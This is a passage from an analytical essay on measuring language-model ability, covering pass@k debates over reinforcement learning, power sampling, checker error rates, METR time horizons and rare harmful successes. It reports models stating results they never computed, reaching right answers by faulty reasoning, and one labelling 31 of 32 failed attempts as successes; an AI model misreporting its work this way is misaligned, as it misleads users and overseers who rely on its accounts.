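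This makes it unlikely that guessing explains most of the base models' successes, though the AIME24 sample is tiny. It is also hard to check such reasoning by eye. In one answer that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the base model has to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain things. It needs to add 195, 367, 562 and 900, which makes 2,024, and subtract 437 + 468, which is 905. It writes 1,924 and 805 instead. Both numbers are too low by 100, so by luck the errors cancel and the model gets the right answer, 73. Its method is sound, though, and it had already rejected two earlier attempts because their results were impossible.

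*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models seem to catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning because they sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one example, a problem describes a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model assumes that the rhombus is a square and puts the crossing point somewhere else, but still gets the correct answer, 480. In another, it sets up a calculation with the wrong numbers, writes "After calculating the values", and states the correct answer without calculating anything.

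Wen and colleagues therefore count a sample as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, is otherwise the same as pass@k. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The trained model's advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was no advantage on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the first two were too easy or already in the training data, and that Minerva's physics problems were too unlike the mathematics used in training.

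There were too many solutions to read by hand, so a smaller model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning in each one three times. Wen and colleagues report results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times. They checked some of the hardest cases themselves.

The judge could pass faulty solutions or fail correct ones. Suppose it passes a faulty solution one time in ten. If its three verdicts were independent, all three would pass the same faulty solution only once in a thousand. But a model's repeated verdicts on the same text probably aren't independent, and when $k$ is large, a single wrongly passed solution is enough for a problem to count as solved. These mistakes would mostly help the base model, if it produces more faulty solutions with correct answers. The judge's instructions also list missing steps as a fault, so it could fail correct but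 sketchy solutions, and those mistakes might help the trained model.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning that the checker never looks at. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. It also assumes that each group of answers is large enough for its average and spread to be stable, and that it contains both correct and incorrect answers. If $p_c$ is the model's current chance of reasoning correctly, the average weights in training approach

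$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for faulty reasoning}.$$

For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $p_c$ is 0.2, the weights are about 1.46 and −0.36. So on average, training makes correct reasoning more likely.

But a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets the same weight as one with correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues admit that $\alpha$ may not be greater than $\beta$ if a model has a bias that happens to produce correct answers, and training could then strengthen the bias. When they repeated the training themselves, the model eventually got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, but a substantial share of its correct answers still contained faulty reasoning.

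The theorem shows that training makes correct reasoning more frequent where the base model already manages it sometimes, which Yue and colleagues would agree with. It doesn't show that training adds anything the base model lacked. If $p_c$ is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reward. The experiment is a stronger reply to them. It requires something like the competence that philosophers think separates a real success from a fluke, but it keeps the low threshold, since one properly reasoned solution in $k$ samples is still enough.

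### Was the ability already there?

If training only makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent, a better sampling method might do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this idea with power sampling, which aims to produce each complete output with a probability proportional to $p(y)^4$, where $p(y)$ is its probability under the base model. This shifts probability toward outputs that were already likely.

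Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it applies the power to one token at a time, not to the whole output. Suppose a model can produce only three two-token outputs: AB with probability 0.4, and BA and BB with probability 0.3 each. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling gives AB a probability of 61%. If we instead apply the fourth power to the first token's probabilities, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, AB gets only 16%. Power sampling accounts for what can follow the first token, which is useful if an early choice can ruin a solution.

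Nobody can compute the rescaled probabilities of all possible outputs, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in the text, has the base model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing its probability with the old version's. The program uses no checker, and on MATH500 it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

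| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The GRPO training used only mathematics, so MATH500 is a fairer comparison than HumanEval, which tests programming. On MATH500, power sampling nearly matches GRPO training, but low temperature alone gives most of the improvement.

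On Harding and Sharadin's definition, these base models probably had the ability all along, at least on MATH500. The definition requires reliable success under some background conditions, and the sampling rule is one of those conditions. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 would then be like the poor light in which Kevin misjudges vases. Power sampling also differs from drawing 10,000 samples and letting a checker pick one, because the base model's own probabilities determine the choice. But it links many calls to the model, so Harding and Sharadin might count the whole set-up as a new model.

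The argument doesn't extend to every rare success. Power sampling helps when the correct solutions are among the model's most probable outputs. If a wrong solution has a probability of 2% and the correct one 1%, raising both to the fourth power increases the odds against the correct solution from 2:1 to 16:1.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that power sampling helps much less on harder problems. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the base model's success rate from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO training raised it to 84.4%. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once and ordinary sampling solved 408, so power sampling's higher success rate came from solving much the same problems more often. On AIME problems, power sampling was no better overall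 than always taking the most probable token.

Zhang and colleagues then sampled answers from the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top next tokens differed. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 per answer. Yet on 120 AIME problems, the success rate rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

Part of this gain was easy to get without the trained model. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its success rate to 13.2%. Changing the opening word changes the background conditions, so this part of the gain looks like an ability that the usual set-up concealed. The rest was harder to reproduce. Making the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate how the trained model checks itself, lowered its success rate to 4.5%. The trained model seems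 to have learned *when* to check, along with many other small choices. The base model sometimes makes those choices too, but none of the sampling rules Zhang and colleagues tried made it do so reliably.

On ordinary pass@256, the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, while the combination solved 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that training created new lines of reasoning, since no finite number of samples can reveal everything a model might produce.

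### Problems gained and problems lost

Total scores can hide gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples, but no longer solved others that the base model had solved. Pass@256 could therefore fall even though the model had started to solve new problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses mainly to problems that the base model rarely solves. It proposes a method to prevent these losses, but says that the method doesn't discover new kinds of solution.

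The choice of training problems affects whether a model gains abilities or only reliability. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a small model on problems that were either easy or hard for it. On OlympiadBench, training on easy problems lowered pass@128 from 68.8% to 66.4%, and training on hard ones raised it to 69.9%. With much longer training on hard problems, the overall score fell because the model forgot how to solve easier ones, but its score on problems the base model had never solved kept rising. Nguyen and colleagues think this explains why researchers had disagreed. In mathematics, base models already solve many problems, so forgetting can hide the gains. On unfamiliar tasks, a model has little to forget, so the gains show up in the overall score.

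Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report larger gains. Their method is designed to address the fact that, in reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. In each of three rounds, they find problems that the model solves rarely or never in 256 samples, train it on 20 to 43 worked solutions by a teacher model, and then use reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

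The base models failed 538 test problems in all 256 samples, counting each model's failures separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these. Cai and colleagues report 350 unsolved problems after training, so the models lost only 38 that they had solved before. Some of the gains could be luck, since 256 failures only put $p$ below about 1.2%, and the unchanged base models would probably have solved a few of the 538 in another 256 samples. But resampling the unchanged models would produce equal numbers of gains and losses on average, so luck alone is very unlikely to produce 226 gains and 38 losses.

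It is less clear how much of this came from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can acquire new reasoning from a teacher's solutions, and Cai and colleagues don't test the effect of such solutions separately. Some of the base scores are also suspiciously low. One DeepSeek model solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems on the first attempt, although Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge other models' reasoning. Perhaps the test's answer format or length limit lowered its score, in which case training may partly have taught it to work within those constraints.

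*AuXSpec* (2026) is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning itself can widen the range of problems a model solves. The task was to write formal specifications for programs. The starting model had already learned from examples, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added. The trained model scored higher at every number of samples $k$, with 96.3% against 85.7% at $k$ = 256. It also did better with eight samples than the starting model did with 256. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved.

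Other results still favour Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on training models, found that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that training makes a model more reliable and "does not expand" what it can solve. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so small a fall, which would be one problem on a test of 30.

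### What the two sides still disagree about

The 2026 results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can bring new problems within reach of a few hundred samples, and that it often puts others out of reach. Researchers can investigate how large each effect is, and how much a model needs a teacher to make progress on problems it fails on every attempt. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, accept Yue and colleagues' account of ordinary training and try to keep more problems within reach by changing how much each answer counts in training. Their method relies more on discouraging wrong answers and gives rarer correct answers more weight.

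The disagreement about the word "ability" would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that a base model may be able to do every step of a problem and still have almost no chance of doing them all in a row. Training that makes the steps more reliable then gives it "a genuinely new capability", even if it learns no new facts. In Epoch AI's ten-step example, raising the success rate at each step from 50% to 90% raises $p$ from one in 1,024 to

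$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

Yue and colleagues would count this as more efficient sampling of solutions the base model already had, provided that the base model had been sampled enough times to find one. But both sides can agree on $p$ before and after training, at every step and for the whole problem, and there is no further fact about the model for an experiment to discover.

People who set different thresholds for ability also describe losses differently. If training lowers $p$ on another problem from one in a thousand to zero, someone who accepts a low enough threshold will say the model has lost an ability, while someone who requires reliable success will say it never had one.

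## When is one success in many enough?

Somebody who wants to use a model can often ask how many failures she can tolerate, without deciding whether the model has the "ability" to do the task. She can tolerate thousands if she needs a proof of one theorem and can recognise a correct proof, but none if she needs the correct dose of a drug from a single answer.

### Many samples and a checker

Suppose a model's success probability on a problem is one in a thousand, and a checker that never makes a mistake looks at every sample. The chance that 5,000 samples include a correct one is

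$$1-0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993.$$

The user therefore gets a correct answer more than 99% of the time, although nearly every sample is wrong.

Now suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. On average, 5,000 samples contain 5 correct answers and 4,995 wrong ones, and about 50 of the wrong ones get through. So only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because it adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion. If the checker wrongly accepts a share $f$ of bad answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

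$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

When $p$ is one in a thousand, half of the accepted answers are right if $f$ is also about one in a thousand. For 99% of them to be right, $f$ has to be about one in 100,000. Rarer successes therefore require a more accurate checker. With a checker that accepts 1% of bad answers, only 9% of the accepted answers are right. Adding a second checker with the same error rate raises that to 91%, but only if the two make their mistakes independently.

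*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, which amounts to pass@k, from precision, which is how often one can pick out the correct samples. With the projects' own tests as the checker, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time repaired 43% with one attempt. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6% for about 11 dollars in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o repaired 24% for 39 dollars.

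On mathematics problems without a checker, most of the benefit of extra samples disappeared. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried choosing a final answer by majority vote, by another model's scores, and by a combination of the two. With the method that gained most, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples if some wrong answer appears more often.

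Their checkers weren't perfect either, and drawing thousands of samples gives a model more chances to match a checker's mistake. For 11.3% of the software faults, the tests could give different results on the same repair, so a repair might pass by luck. One school mathematics problem had a wrong answer in the answer key. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 samples, but the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct did, and so got credit for a problem that the larger model had apparently failed.

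A checker may also test for the wrong thing. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the security firm Veracode that about 45% of AI-written programs that pass all their functional tests contain a serious security flaw. Someone who draws samples until one passes the tests may end up with one of these flawed programs.

Proof checkers are much more dependable. When Adamczewski and Bloom tested GPT-6 Astra on open Erdős conjectures, it settled two of them, each in one of three attempts. One success is enough for anyone who wanted those conjectures settled, and the four failed attempts are no reason to doubt the proofs. The 56 conjectures on which every attempt failed matter more to someone deciding whether to pay for another attempt.

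Even so, a proof checker can only check the statement it is given. Ganguly and colleagues had models translate ordinary questions into a formal language and pass them to a solver, a program that tests whether formal statements are consistent. If the model leaves out a premise, the solver may correctly answer a different question. This is less of a problem when a person has written the formal statement in advance, because she has to check it only once, however many attempts the model makes.

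Their paper describes another use for rare successes. They sampled a teacher model repeatedly and kept the runs that reached the right answer and used the solver properly. They then trained other models on those runs, and afterwards on comparisons between good runs and worse ones. The teacher needed only some chance of producing a good run. After this training, the smallest model solved 91.7% of the test problems in all four attempts, up from 64.1%. As with a proof, a single success is enough here because anyone who recognises it can keep it and discard the failures.

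### The model or the model with its checker?

When 5,000 samples and a checker produce a correct answer, we could say that the model can solve the problem, or only that the whole set-up can. The same question arises for Susie, who hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws. If she throws a dart every ten seconds for five hours, her 1,800 throws give her an 83% chance of at least one bullseye. It seems fair to say that she can probably hit the bullseye this afternoon, but misleading to say that she can hit it on this throw. These judgments are consistent because hitting the bullseye once in an afternoon is much easier than hitting it on a particular throw.

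Kenny's pack of cards gives a clearer example. Someone who draws a single card without looking can't pick a red card on request. If they can look at each card and keep drawing, they are certain to find a red one within 27 draws, because only 26 cards are black. This meets even the accounts of ability that require a guarantee. Someone who draws 27 cards without looking at any of them is also certain to hold a red card, but can't pick one out.

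Susie can see when she hits the bullseye, but a model may not be able to identify its own successes. In Suvarna and colleagues' test, a small model labelled 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was. In such a case, the ability to deliver a correct answer belongs to the model and the checker together.

To see how much the model contributes, we can keep the checker but replace the model with UNIFORM, the program that ignores the question. UNIFORM won't find a proof of a hard theorem in any realistic amount of time. But it will do almost as well as any model on a yes-or-no question, because a perfect checker can already answer the question. So success with a checker is evidence about the model only when finding an answer is much harder than checking one.

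Harding and Sharadin count a feature of the set-up as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation. If everyone always tested a model with the same proof checker and 5,000 samples, the checker and the sampling procedure would count as part of the model. This rule is sensible for a product whose maker sells it with a checker. It also means that a model could gain an ability because evaluators changed their habits, but Harding and Sharadin accept that the choice of what counts as part of the model is "largely conventional".

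### When every answer counts

Many users have no checker, or no time for a second attempt. Jiang and colleagues point out that an engineer runs a coding agent once on a job and needs it to work, rather than running it fifty times and choosing the best result.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models are from that standard on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four similar questions, and 18 models were asked each question six times. The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time. When a family counted only if the model would answer all four questions correctly on every one of four attempts, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, with 92.4%.

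All five models scored 100% when one correct answer among the 16 was enough. Kelly and colleagues conclude that when the leading models fail these questions, the cause is rarely a lack of underlying capability. But the 16 answers are to four different questions. A model that always solved three of them and never solved the fourth would score 100% by the lenient standard and zero by the strict one, even though it was consistent on each question.

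GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to that pattern. It would get 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four attempts and 97.5% right all four times, so it nearly always gets a question right every time or wrong every time. If its errors had been spread evenly over the questions, its strict score would have been only

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70.$$

Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six samples. The model's successes on very similar questions don't show that it can answer these.

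Kelly and colleagues have better evidence that models seldom lack the ability to answer a whole kind of question. Failing one question in a family of four makes a model only slightly more likely to fail the other three, whereas the effect should be large if the model lacked some general skill. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score is 80.5%, and it would have been 77.4% if failures on the four questions had been unrelated. A particular picture or wording often seems to cause the failure. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of the question.

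The scores are weak evidence of how models handle everyday requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The strict standard is also hard for people to meet. Four people each tried the first question in every family once, without tools, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136. A single person might be more consistent than four different people, but nobody tested that.

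What counts as a failure also depends on why someone is asking. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its strict score by 4.4 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which makes sense for a user who needed an answer. If someone wants to know what the model could do if it tried, it makes sense to discard refusals, as Harding and Sharadin's procedure would.

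### Fifty per cent or eighty?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, states its success thresholds openly. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task.

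The choice makes a large difference. GPT-5's time horizon in 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported. METR got such figures by fitting a curve in which the odds of success depend on the task's length $t$ and the 50% horizon $h$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t)$$

GPT-5's two horizons imply that $\beta$ is about 0.81. We can then work out its horizon at any other threshold.

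| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 99% | 29 seconds |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 0.1% | about 11,000 hours |

The last figure is more than five years of full-time work. Neither it nor the 29 seconds is a real measurement, since both come from extrapolating the curve far beyond its middle. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the curve has the wrong shape for short tasks. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take about 2. Even so, the table shows why a time horizon means very little without a success rate.

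By 2026 many of METR's tasks had become too easy for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the added tasks, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Repeated sampling is a poor way to address that kind of failure, because a member of staff has to read every attempt.

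The choice of tasks can matter even more than the choice of threshold. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons estimated from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, though Naam extrapolated the estimates from a general index of benchmark scores. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% shortened GPT-5's horizon by a much smaller factor, about five and a half. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and that none met the standard an employer would set.

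METR's method is also more lenient with people than with models, because it counts only the models' failures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that the human time for a task is the average over *successful* human attempts. Taking human failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### When one success is one too many

When a capability is harmful, even a low success rate may be too high. Harding and Sharadin allow that we may be concerned if a model produces hate speech in any situation at all. The hateful answer itself does the damage, so nobody has to pick it out from the other answers. If a model answers 100 million requests a day and one answer in a million is hateful, it will produce about 100 hateful answers a day.

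Still, some probabilities above zero are too small to worry about. The concern depends roughly on the success probability multiplied by the number of samples that people will draw. UNIFORM could produce hate speech too, but nobody would ban it, because for UNIFORM this product is practically zero.

An attacker trying to break into a computer system is more like the user with a checker, since he can usually tell whether he has got in. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts at some break-in, and a safety institute tests it ten times. The institute has a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who can make 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one.

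If the institute does see one success in ten, it has learned that the break-in is probably within reach of anyone who can afford a few hundred attempts. Whether that is dangerous depends on what failure costs. An attacker may be able to practise in private on a copy of the software. But suppose he has to attack the real system, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting defenders who then shut him out. His chance of ever getting in is then

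$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.1} \approx 0.09.$$

A low success rate can also hide a strong ability. Suppose a model produces a harmful output every time it tries, but a filter blocks all but one in a thousand of them. From outside, it looks the same as a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Harding and Sharadin consider a perfect filter and conclude that the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability in that deployment. So an evaluator also needs to test the model without its filter, because someone who stole the model would run it without the filter.

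The ability that matters may be the user's rather than the model's. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software using a model, although the model can't create it alone. Conversely, if the model gives correct instructions once in a thousand attempts and the user can't tell which ones are correct, she may be no more able to do harm than before.

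### Does the purpose set the threshold?

These cases might suggest that how often a model must succeed to have an ability depends on the purpose. The mathematician with a proof checker could then truly say that the model can solve her problem, while someone with no checker and only one attempt could truly say that it can't. The obvious objection is that an ability shouldn't depend on the evaluator's interests, since the model doesn't change when the mathematician buys a proof checker.

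Jaster's view suggests that the two speakers don't contradict each other, because "can" sets a different standard in each context, much as "tall" does for jockeys and basketball players. The model's probability of success is the same for both speakers. This answers the objection, but it also means that a listener would learn almost nothing from "The model can solve it" unless she knew which standard the speaker had in mind.

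A better answer for many of these cases is to keep the threshold fixed and let the purpose determine the *task*. Suppose we always require 99%. The mathematician wants to know whether the model and checker can find a proof within 5,000 samples, and they can. The other user wants to know whether the model can give a correct answer in one sample, and it can't. Their interests determine which question each asks, but not the answer. Harding and Sharadin treat Kevin in much the same way when they imagine him working for an auctioneer who shows him only vases he has already seen. He can do the job, although he has no general ability to detect forgeries.

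This also helps with the batter, who hits safely in 30% of his turns. His team wants hits over a season, and in 500 turns he will almost certainly get more than 100. Kenny remains a poor speller by the same test. If he guesses at "seize" ten times, he has a 99.9% chance of writing it correctly at least once, but he can't tell which attempts are right. He could check them in a dictionary, but we would then credit most of his success to the dictionary.

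Changing the task doesn't remove every choice of threshold. METR's 50% and 80% horizons both concern single attempts at the same tasks, and neither rate is the correct standard for being able to do a task. METR doesn't have to choose between them because each horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, which is a fact about the model whichever rate the reader cares about.

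For harmful capabilities, the low threshold is better understood as a rule about when to act. If a model would complete some attack once in a thousand attempts, a company may have good reason to withhold the model, because people will make many attempts. The company doesn't also have to claim that the model is able to carry out the attack. Harding and Sharadin infer from our concern about rare successes that the threshold for reliability depends on the capability. But that concern justifies more testing and stricter precautions whether or not we call the successes flukes.
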